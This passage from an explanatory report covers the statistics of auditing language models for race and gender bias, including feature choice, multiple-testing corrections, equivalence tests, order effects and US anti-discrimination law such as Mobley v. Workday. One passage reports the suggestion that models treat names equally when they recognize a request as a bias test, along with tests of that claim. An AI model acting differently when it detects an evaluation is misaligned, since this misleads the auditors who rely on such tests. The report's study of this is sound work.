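Adding everything into one total score creates the opposite problem, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. Extraversion combines warmth, on which women score higher, with dominance, on which men do, so the overall difference in extraversion is small. In the 1993 personality data, women scored higher on warmth (d = 0.50), men scored higher on dominance (d = 0.27), and the correlation between the two traits was about 0.15. Adding the two scores would give a sex difference of only d = 0.15, while D for the same two traits is 0.61.

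An AI audit can miss differences in the same way if it reports one score for quality, or for a broad trait, as Choi and colleagues did with emotionality and five other traits. Suppose a model's career advice to women is more encouraging by d = 0.3, and its advice to men is more specific by the same amount. If a grader adds encouragement and specificity together, the average gap in the total is zero. If the two qualities are uncorrelated, D is 0.42. But D has no sign, so the auditor also needs the separate differences to see which group got which kind of advice.

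### Choosing the features first

An auditor with enough features to choose from can nearly always find some that separate two groups in the data at hand. *Watch-wearing as a marker of conscientiousness* compared people who do and don't wear watches on five personality traits. D was 0.69 in the sample the researchers explored first and 0.23 in the sample they used to confirm the result. Joel and colleagues picked the ten brain regions with the largest sex differences in each of two samples, and only two regions were on both lists.

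The library audits show that the choice of features can change the conclusion. The 2026 audit seems to reuse the university answers from 2025, since the three models' average answer lengths are identical and the figures for "dear" are almost identical. In 2025, with 120 words as features, one classifier guessed race correctly from Llama's answers 18.6% of the time, significantly more often than chance. In 2026, with 50 words, the same type of classifier was correct 17.2% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

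Overlapping features also cause difficulty. *Sexual Dimorphism in Language, and the Gender Shift Hypothesis of Homosexuality* measured 24 categories of words in novels by women and men, but the negative emotion category already included the words counted under anger, anxiety and sadness. To calculate D, the study used only articles, personal pronouns and numbers, which do not overlap. Those three gave a D of 1.13, although a novel's use of articles doesn't make it better or worse.

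An auditor of a library chatbot could avoid most of these problems by writing down beforehand what a patron needs from an answer, such as correct facts, working references, a suitable reading level and courtesy. The auditor would then collect at least 100 answers for each item and report the difference on each item alongside D. The auditor can still use a classifier that looks at all the words to search for differences nobody thought of, if whatever it finds is then tested on new answers.

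## Why do audits of similar models reach different verdicts?

Audits of language models differ on which groups the models favor. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favored women and non-White job candidates, while other teams have found the opposite. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) applied one hiring test to ten base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The estimated effect of being Black on the hiring outcome ranged from −0.07 for Gemma 3 to +0.04 for GLM 4.

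Audits have also contradicted each other about a single model, GPT-3.5. In one 2024 study, Nghiem and three colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B selected women's names more often than men's when given several candidates, but assigned women lower salaries when given one candidate at a time.

### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that such contradictions come from the form of the question. He gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, requests for help with medical costs, rent or education. All 14 are older than the strongest models of December 2026. The claimants' names suggested their race and gender. Each model rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests together, and divided $10,000 among several claimants. The table compares each group with White claimants, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A negative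 ranking figure means a lower priority.

| Group | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No significant difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

Lukk concludes that the format changes the direction of bias, but only the result for Asian claimants clearly reverses. The interval for the ranking of Hispanic claimants just includes zero. Black claimants had an advantage in one format and no detectable difference in the other.

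When the requests differed only in the name, the typical model gave every claimant the same amount. When they also described different situations, with names balanced across situations, equal splits by race almost disappeared, and the average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that models may recognize the simpler version as a test of bias. However, his average ignores the direction of each model's gap, so random variation adds to it instead of cancelling out. Allocations vary more when the situations differ, so even an unbiased model would show some gap. Estimating that gap, the noise floor, would show how much of the $121 to attribute to the names.

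### Does the reversal occur in hiring, lending and triage?

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested Lukk's reversal in three more heavily regulated fields. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since surpassed all five. The main test used 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases, each under 40 names. The models rated each file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked files in groups of four.

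Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 contrasts, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's, in each combination of three fields and three formats. If names had no effect, 36 tests at the 0.05 level would produce about two false alarms on average. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results. With 36 tests, a result that is the only one with a small p-value must fall below about 0.0014 to count as significant. None of the 36 contrasts was significant after the correction.

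The results closest to significance were in ratings. Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names in hiring (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074). The lending interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, which is too large to be significant after correction for 36 tests. It would have been significant if the same correction had covered only three tests, one for each field, of Lukk's finding of higher ratings for Black claimants. The verdict therefore depends partly on how many other tests the auditor includes in the correction.

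A strict correction also affects the size of the biases an audit reports. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that five of seven models favored women, by 3 to 5 percentage points. It treats these effects as lower bounds because its corrections suppress borderline results. The corrections probably hid some biases, but the effects that survive a strict threshold tend to be overestimates, because an estimate is more likely to pass if chance has made it too large.

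In their main test, Vohra and Ravikiran examined whether the gap between Black and White names in hiring changes from rating to ranking. They estimated the change at 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They acknowledge that this interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported, so the test could not settle the question by itself.

### Showing that a difference is small

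An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and looks for evidence against it. Failing to find that evidence may only mean that the sample was too small. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as a margin the auditor has fixed in advance. The auditor can reject that assumption only if the data are precise enough. In practice, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 0.05 level.)

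For ratings, Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.090 points, Lukk's estimate for Black claimants. The 90% interval for hiring runs from about 0.01 to 0.084, so it excludes both zero and a difference as large as the margin. A difference can be statistically significant and still smaller than the margin, because one test compares it with zero and the other compares it with the margin.

For rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions. The original hiring sample was too small to rule out a difference beyond that, because its interval reached 0.174. After seeing that estimate, Vohra and Ravikiran added 12,000 ranked applications, and the interval then reached only 0.052. They could therefore rule out differences beyond the margins for ratings in all three fields, but for rankings only in hiring. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking differences the study could reliably detect were 0.132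 and 0.232 positions, both well above the margin.

A more serious gap is that the equivalence test compares Black names with White ones, while its ranking margin comes from Lukk's result for Asian claimants. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants, so the test rules out a penalty that he had not reported. For Asian names in hiring, the estimated change between formats has an interval from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations. Lukk's reversal for Asian claimants would be roughly 0.1 on that scale, so the one reversal that was clear in his data could also exist in hiring.

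### Similar gaps, different verdicts

The files in this test came from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which had reached a third verdict. It tested three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and the much older Llama 3.1 8B on 7,909 decisions. Each file was tested under six names, each combining a gender with a White, Black or Hispanic identity.

An early draft of a paper by Morla and colleagues reported substantial disparity because the range of scores across six names was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs with the same name. But chance alone makes the range of six scores about 2.25 times the difference between two, which accounts for almost all of the apparent disparity. When they compared the ranges with the noise expected across six runs, the number of results above the noise floor fell from 32 of 40 to 10. Most of those 10 were unreliable because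 the model's answers hardly varied between runs.

They also used a permutation test to check whether the same groups tended to score higher across files. It found a significant pattern in four of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt, and all four were in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The range and the permutation test can disagree because a small difference that recurs in the same direction may not widen the range, and the range may be wide even when a different group scores highest in each file.

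The three audits look more alike when their gaps are expressed as a share of the rating scale, a conversion made for this report. A scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so a gap of 0.09 points is 2.3% of the scale.

| Audit | What it compared | Gap as share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lukk, aid requests | Black above White | 2.3% |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, hiring | Black above White | 1.2% |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, lending | Black above White | 1.1% |
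| Vohra and Ravikiran, triage | Black above White | 0.1% |
| Morla and colleagues, four hiring results | Highest of six groups above White men | 1.4–2.7% |

The last row is probably too high, since it covers only the significant results and uses the highest of several groups. But all three audits are compatible with models scoring White names slightly lower when they rate one file at a time. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Lukk's estimate and Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring estimate about one time in five. Their ratings data differ little, although Lukk called his result an advantage for minorities and Vohra and Ravikiran called theirs a null result.

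### Forced choices and the order of the list

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) shows that an audit's verdict can depend heavily on which answers the models are allowed to give. The study tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, all far smaller than the strongest models of December 2026. The résumés had no names, but some included a paragraph about activities that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When the models compared résumés in pairs and could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. When they had to pick a winner, they mostly picked the résumé listed first.

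When the models had to choose between the Anglo version and another, they selected the other candidates at 39% of the Anglo candidates' rate, a selection ratio of 0.39. Under the four-fifths rule, a rough screening test in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. Chen and Xiao call the disparity spurious because it disappeared when the models could declare a tie. They attribute it to the order of the résumés and to the models' preference for more complete ones.

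Those explanations seem incomplete. If every pair appeared in both orders, a preference for the first résumé would help both groups equally, and both résumés in these pairs contained the extra paragraph. Something in the text must have influenced the choice, though probably only slightly. If a model would always give two résumés 80.0 and 80.1 points, a forced choice would always select the second. The ratio therefore measures how consistently the model prefers one résumé, not how much higher it scores that résumé. When the models scored résumés separately, any common difference between the Anglo and other versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. The 0.39 would matter little to an employer who used those scores, but it would be a real problem for one who forced the model to choose between near-equal candidates.

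Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, unlike the earlier ranking audits, so their result does not rule out a reversal under forced ranking. Their models tied every set of files that differed only in a racially distinctive name, but they also tied every control set, in which the files differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. This weakens Lukk's argument that equal treatment is specific to race and gender. His comparison requests gave different causes for the claimant's need, and the cause is a relevant reason to treat requests differently.

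Measuring whether the models recognize an audit is hard for a similar reason. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them several possible purposes to choose from, the models chose "a test of fairness" for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of the control sets, in which all the names came from one group. When asked an open question, they described only 2% of the disguised sets as tests of fairness or bias.

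The order of the list can matter as much as the names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first improved rank by 0.11 positions (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data are too imprecise to establish that order matters more.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, found a larger order effect. Rozado had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in situations such as promotion, university admission and a loan application. They chose the first-listed person 57.2% of the time and the woman 56.4% of the time. Each pair of documents appeared twice with the genders swapped, so the preference for the first person could not have caused the preference for women. However, the documents stayed in the same order, and the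 better one may have come first more often by chance. With about 600 pairs, chance could account for some of the order effect but probably not all of it.

Both preferences weakened or disappeared when being selected was bad for the person, as in a layoff or an eviction. In those cases, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time. An auditor who tested only promotions and one who tested only layoffs would report different gender biases for the same 20 models.

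### Equal averages, unequal uncertainty

An audit's verdict could also depend on the quality of the applications. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this problem in 1993 for field experiments that send employers matched applications from different groups. A CV omits much of what determines how well someone will work. Suppose an employer assumes that two groups have the same average on these hidden qualities but that one group varies more. An applicant with a weak CV then seems more likely to meet the employer's standard if they come from the more variable group, because more of its members would have hidden strengths that make up for the CV. An applicant with a strong CV seems less likely to meet it if they come from that group, because more of its members would have hidden weaknesses.

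Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, sets this out formally. For normally distributed hidden qualities, the chance of a callback is

callback rate = Φ((q + g − c) / s)

where q is the quality shown on the CV, c is the employer's standard, s is the standard deviation of the hidden qualities, and g is any bonus or penalty the employer applies to the group. With no penalty and standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, the rates are:

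| Employer's standard | Callback rate, s = 1 | Callback rate, s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit above the CVs' average | 16% | 20% |
| At the CVs' average | 50% | 50% |
| One unit below the CVs' average | 84% | 80% |

Which group gets more callbacks depends on how high the standard is, even though the table assumes equal averages and no penalty for either group. At the high standard, the less variable group's callback rate is 78% of the other's, which fails the four-fifths rule. Researchers who use CVs of only one quality would see a single row of this table and could report discrimination against either group, or none.

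Neumark's correction requires CVs that differ in quality. Converting the callback rates back into positions on the normal curve gives −1, 0 and +1 for the first group and −0.83, 0 and +0.83 for the second. Each unit of quality therefore moves the first group's position by 1 and the second's by 0.83, and dividing 1 by 0.83 recovers the ratio of the spreads, 1.2. Both groups reach a 50% callback rate at the same quality, so there is no penalty. If the second group had needed a CV 0.3 units better to reach 50%, the penalty would have been 0.3.

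The method works only if employers value the qualifications equally in both groups. If they discount a degree because a Black applicant holds it, the degree will have less effect on that applicant's callbacks, and this discrimination will look like a larger spread. With several qualifications, Neumark can partly check the assumption, because a larger spread should weaken all their effects by the same proportion.

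He applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, in which the US callback rate was about 9.7% for applicants with White-sounding names and about three percentage points lower for those with Black-sounding names. For the full sample, he estimated that the spread was 1.26 to 1.37 times as large for Black applicants. When callback rates are this low, a larger spread raises a group's callback rate, so it hid part of the penalty. Without this effect, the estimated gap would have been 7 to 9 points. These estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the spreads was not statistically significant.

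*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) applied the same correction to ten experiments. The evidence of discrimination in housing remained. In the labor market, about half the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some may have lost significance only because the correction made the estimates less precise. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, the correction raised the standard error of the estimated penalty from 0.6 percentage points to about 4.

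No published study appears to have tested for the Heckman–Siegelman problem in language models, so its role in AI audits is a hypothesis. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) came close by reporting acceptance rates at different levels of stated qualifications, but it did not estimate the spreads. A model would produce the pattern, even without beliefs about hidden qualities, if its decisions depended less on stated qualifications for names that suggest one group. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants and favored White-coded names. That result could fit the hypothesis, but an ordinary preference for White names would explain it just as well.

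The direction would also depend on the source of the extra uncertainty. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) models human employers who judge one group's applications less accurately. An employer who knows that a judgment is unreliable moves it towards the average, so fewer applicants from that group pass a high standard. Heckman and Siegelman's argument predicts the opposite for a group whose hidden qualities vary more.

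### When is a null result informative?

An auditor who finds no bias needs to show that the audit would have detected a bias large enough to matter. The auditor should base that size on how an employer or lender will use the scores rather than on an earlier study's estimate, which may have no practical significance. Vohra and Ravikiran's margin of 0.090 rating points is about 0.07 standard deviations. If an employer shortlists about half the applicants and the ratings are roughly normal, a gap of that size changes a group's pass rate by nearly three percentage points. At a large employer, even a gap smaller than the margin could affect many people.

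An equivalence test with a small margin needs a large sample. If the true gap is zero, an auditor needs roughly 1,700 independent scores per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 0.1 standard deviations, and four times as many for a margin of 0.05. Using the same files for both groups reduces these numbers because differences between files cancel out. The test should also cover the same group, field and format as the claim it is meant to check.

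The auditor can test the whole procedure by adding a known bias to the data and checking whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings and recovered planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero. The planted bias should be as small as the margin, because recovering a large bias does not show that the audit can detect a small one.

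An audit of yes-or-no decisions also needs borderline cases to detect bias. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, the gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, or about one decision in the 600 made for each group. The margin of error was so small that nearly every application must have received the same decision under every name. The test used only 12 applications, and few of them may have been close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision.

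The groups must also receive the same mix of applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, one version seemed to lower the ratings of Black names by 0.32 points. A flaw in the schedule had paired those names with weaker applications, and the effect disappeared when they assigned the applications evenly. A similar mistake could hide a real bias by giving the disadvantaged group stronger applications.

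Finding no gap between names does not rule out bias from other signs of a person's background. Chen and Xiao's models identified the intended background from the résumé's prose 76% of the time on average, even when the résumés had no names and did not differ in the languages listed. An audit of a hiring system therefore needs to vary those other signs too, and to use the same question format and range of applicants as the employer will. Including weak, borderline and strong résumés would also provide the data for Neumark's correction and show whether an overall gap near zero comes from opposite gaps among the weak and strong ones.

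## When may a group average be used to judge a single case?

An average can mislead when someone applies it to a single person or a single output of an AI system. Women average lower on dominance than men, but an employer may be wrong to assume that a particular woman is less dominant. If an AI system accepts women and men at the same rate, the employer may also be wrong to assume that it rejected her fairly.

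Judging a single output by the system's average can miss bias or find it where there is none. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini had almost no average racial gap, but some of its decisions changed with the name, so its average can't show that a particular rejection was unbiased. GPT-3.5-turbo favored White-coded names on average, but most applications it rejected under a Black-coded name were also rejected under the paired White-coded name, so its average can't show that race caused a particular rejection.

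### How much does a group reveal about a person?

For two groups of equal size and equal spread, the share of the total variance that group membership explains is

d² / (d² + 4)

At d = 0.2, group membership explains about 1% of the variance in scores. On the earlier test, with group averages of 103 and 100 and a standard deviation of 15, an employer who guessed 101.5 for everyone would have a typical error of 15.07 points. Guessing each person's group average instead would reduce the error to 15.00.

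A score is also weak evidence of group membership when d is small. If the scores follow normal curves, the odds that someone belongs to the higher group are e^(d × z) to 1, where z is how many standard deviations the score lies above the midpoint between the two averages. At d = 0.2, a score one standard deviation above the midpoint gives odds of 1.22 to 1, a probability of 55%. At d = 2.0, the same position gives odds of 7.4 to 1, and group membership explains half the variance.

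### The ecological fallacy

A correlation between groups can even have the opposite sign from the correlation between individuals. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 US census to compare illiteracy with place of birth. States with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53. But individual immigrants were slightly more likely than the native-born to be illiterate, with a correlation of +0.12. Both results were possible because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how individuals behave from a correlation between groups.

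An AI audit could make the same mistake by comparing employers. If the employers that attract more women also have lower standards, acceptance rates will rise with the share of women among the applicants, even if the model gives individual women lower scores because of their names.

Results from many people can also misdescribe one person over time. Skilled typists tend to be faster and more accurate than others, but a typist who speeds up will usually make more mistakes. In *Lack of Group-to-Individual Generalizability Is a Threat to Human Subjects Research* (2018), Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus looked for such mismatches in six data sets with repeated measurements of the same people. The averages for groups and individuals roughly agreed, but the variance was two to four times larger for individuals. Fisher and colleagues used a strict condition for generalizing, under which variation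 between people must match variation over time. Adolf and Fried replied in 2019 that a process can fail this condition and still allow some generalization. Researchers should therefore check for each question whether a group result holds for individuals.

### The case for using the average

The best argument for using group averages is that evidence about individuals is often unreliable. Someone who scores 120 on a test with an average of 100 has probably had some good luck, because more people have a true score slightly below 120 than slightly above it. In the 1920s, the psychologist Truman Kelley gave a formula that corrects for this:

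estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between people. If it is 0.8, an applicant who scores 120 has an estimated true score of 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 103 = 116.6 in the higher group and 116.0 in the lower. The 0.6-point difference is small compared with the 6-point typical error of either estimate. But if the employer sets a cutoff of 116.3 for the estimated true score, an applicant from the higher group who scores 120 gets the job and one from the lower group with the same score doesn't.

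Theories of statistical discrimination rest on this logic. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, showed that an unprejudiced employer who wanted only accurate estimates would treat applicants with equal scores differently depending on their group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, also considered groups with equal averages when the test is less reliable for one of them. Suppose both groups average 100, and the reliability is 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The employer would then estimate an applicant who scores 120 at 116 in the first group and 110 in the second, and an applicant who scores 80 at 84 and 90. Strong applicants from the second group lose and weak ones gain. They pointed out that these gains and losses cancel out, so unequal reliability can't explain lower average pay unless employers also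 dislike uncertainty.

Kelley's formula doesn't specify which group's average to use. If the applicant who scored 120 attended a school whose students average 110, and reliability is the same, the estimate becomes 118. The formula also takes the averages as given, although employers can influence them. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed that if employers expect less of a group, its members may have less reason to acquire skills, and their lower skills then confirm the expectation.

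The group average matters less when there is better evidence about the individual. A second, equally good test would raise the reliability of the combined score from 0.8 to 0.89 and cut the difference between the two applicants' estimates from 0.6 points to 0.33. Four tests would cut the difference to 0.18. The argument from accuracy is therefore weakest where an employer could easily have tested the applicant again.

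### Manhart and Teal

US law restricts the use of group averages even when they are accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a pension plan that charged women about 15% more than men because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the generalization as true but held that the plan violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex. Many women die younger than the average man, and they would have paid more than men without receiving more in benefits.

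Chief Justice Burger objected that nobody can predict how long a particular employee will live, so a pension plan has to rely on some average. The majority replied that insurance always makes some people subsidize others, and that employers could pool women and men just as they pool healthy and unhealthy people. With this reply, the majority addressed who should pay for the uncertainty, without disputing that separate averages for women and men would predict costs more accurately.

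*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned whether an employer could use its overall promotion rates to defend an exam with unequal pass rates. Candidates for promotion in a state agency had to pass a written exam, which 54% of the 48 Black candidates and 80% of the 259 White candidates passed. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the White candidates, and argued that this result excused the exam. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, because the promotions did nothing for the Black candidates who had failed. Justice Powell argued in dissent that since the plaintiffs had used group pass rates to challenge the exam, the state should be able to use group promotion rates to defend it.

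Under *Teal*, an employer could not excuse a biased screening model by favoring the disadvantaged group at the interview stage. *Teal* is less useful to applicants who lose out because of symmetric instability, because the exam in that case had a large average gap between groups, and a symmetrically unstable model has none at any stage.

### Group fairness and individual fairness

Computer scientists make a similar distinction. Group fairness compares rates, such as the shares of women and men that a model accepts. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) argued that equal rates are not enough. An employer could achieve them by deliberately interviewing the weakest members of one group. Their failure would then seem to justify preferring the other group.

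Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. For any two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ s(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities the model gives for each possible outcome for person x. D measures how different two such sets are, and s measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision. If s is 0.05, for example, their chances of acceptance may differ by at most five percentage points.

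In a name-swap audit, the two files differ only in the name, so s is zero and individual fairness requires that both have the same chance of acceptance. A model that accepts a file 50% of the time under either name meets this condition, even though half its paired decisions will differ at random. A model violates it by reacting consistently to the name, for example by accepting a file 50% of the time under one name and 60% under the other, even if it does the opposite with another file and the average gap is zero.

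Defining s is harder for two different people. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) argues that deciding, for example, whether an applicant with lower grades from a worse school is as qualified as another applicant requires the same moral judgments as group fairness, such as which disadvantages a decision should correct. Binns argues that individual and group fairness need not conflict in principle, though particular measures of them can.

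### The four-fifths rule and Local Law 144

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. In *Teal*, the Black candidates' pass rate was 68% of the White candidates', below the rule's 80% threshold.

The same difference between groups can pass or fail the rule, depending on how selective the employer is. For two normal curves with d = 0.2, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.85 when the pass mark is halfway between the averages, 0.75 when it is one standard deviation above the lower average, and 0.63 when it is two standard deviations above it. Comparing only acceptance rates can also hide a difference in rejection rates. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted Black-coded applicants at 98% of the White-coded rate, which easily passes the rule, but it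 rejected them 27% more often.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of an independent bias audit from the past year. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's. If it scores them, the auditor makes the same comparison with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so employers can keep using a tool with a poor result. Employers that break the law's requirements can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

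Using the median as the cutoff can hide group differences among the top applicants. If two groups have equal averages and a variance ratio of 1.2, half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio of their rates is 1.0. But an employer who interviewed only applicants more than two standard deviations above the average would interview members of the less variable group at 67% of the other group's rate.

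Combining data from several employers can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions, as combining engineering and nursing jobs did in an earlier example. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites Stanford research that found a tool can pass an audit in aggregate and still systematically screen out some groups.

Neither the four-fifths rule nor Local Law 144 requires a name-swap test. When the ratios come from real applicants, a low ratio may reflect differences in the applicants' qualifications as well as the effect of the tool.

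### Disparate impact in 2026

The four-fifths rule is mainly useful for claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm one group, whatever the employer intended. The Trump administration opposes such claims. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the office would limit liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Plaintiffs would also have to show that the practice caused the disparity.

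The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines. The federal agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the National Law Review noted that the agency had not yet issued a final rule. The rescission would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines.

These steps don't repeal disparate-impact law, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law's protections cover AI screening. The Supreme Court could still narrow those protections, since it has a disparate-impact case before it that may affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*. States are also acting. Mills reports that since October 2026,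 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

If courts adopted the Justice Department's view, an average gap would matter only as evidence of intent and cause. A name-swap audit would then probably help a plaintiff more than a four-fifths ratio, because it isolates the effect of the name.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading AI case concerns Workday, which sells recruiting software to large employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and that employers rejected him every time. The radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that Judge Rita Lin allowed disparate-impact claims but rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate. Workday denies the allegations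 and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications" (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026).

On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed most of the plaintiffs' new claims to proceed. She allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. She also allowed a claim that the tools screen out people through signs of illness such as medical leave. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it. Lin did not certify a class or decide whether Workday had discriminated, although Gao and colleagues describe the ruling as requiring Workday to face class-action claims.

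Mobley's rejections show how an average can mislead about one person. According to the plaintiffs, Workday's software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 for every 100 applications. If Mobley had that chance each time, and the decisions were independent, he would have had less than one chance in 2,500 of getting no offers from 100 applications. But people's chances differ widely. Someone with a 2% chance at each job would get no offers from 100 applications 13% of the time, even without discrimination.

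The plaintiffs also want to sue as a group, so the court must consider whether they can rely on a general pattern instead of proving each case individually. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), she reasoned that Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. She wrote in her order, quoted by People of Color in Tech (2026), that the applicants are alike because they allegedly had to "compete on unequal footing". If unequal competition is itself the injury, the plaintiffs may be able to prove it with a general pattern, without showing why each person was rejected.

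More than 15,000 people have joined the case. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them. This is a serious objection, because an average effect can't have harmed someone the tool never scored. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes a weaker argument from the same filings. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail at any employer, so it would be more informative to compare groups' rejection rates with and without the feature. Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

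### Testing one disputed output

An auditor who can rerun an AI system doesn't have to judge a single decision by the system's average. The following procedure adapts controls that Seshadri and colleagues and other researchers have used on large sets of CVs:

1. Recreate the original conditions, including the model version, prompt, settings and file. If the system ranks applicants, include the same competitors.
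2. Repeat the original request about 100 times. Leave the disputed decision out of the count, because nobody would have disputed a favorable one.
3. Replace the name with each of about ten names from the other group, and run each version equally often.
4. Do the same with about ten other names from the applicant's own group. The names should be about equally common, since a model may react to rare names. Seshadri and colleagues matched names by their frequency in a large collection of text used to train language models.
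5. Compare the two groups of names with a permutation test that keeps each name's runs together.

For an applicant whom the system rejected, the acceptance rates might show one of these patterns:

| Original name | Other names, same group | Names from the other group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | The name made no difference |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Chance decided the outcome |
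| 10% | 60% | 60% | The model reacts to this particular name |
| 10% | 10% | 60% | The model reacts to the group |

Even in the last row, the file could have been rejected under another name. The system rejects it 90% of the time under the original name and 40% of the time under names from the other group. So between 50 and 60 of every 90 rejections (56% to 67%) would have been acceptances under a name from the other group, and the name probably made the difference. If the rejection rates were 50% and 40%, the range would be 20% to 100%.

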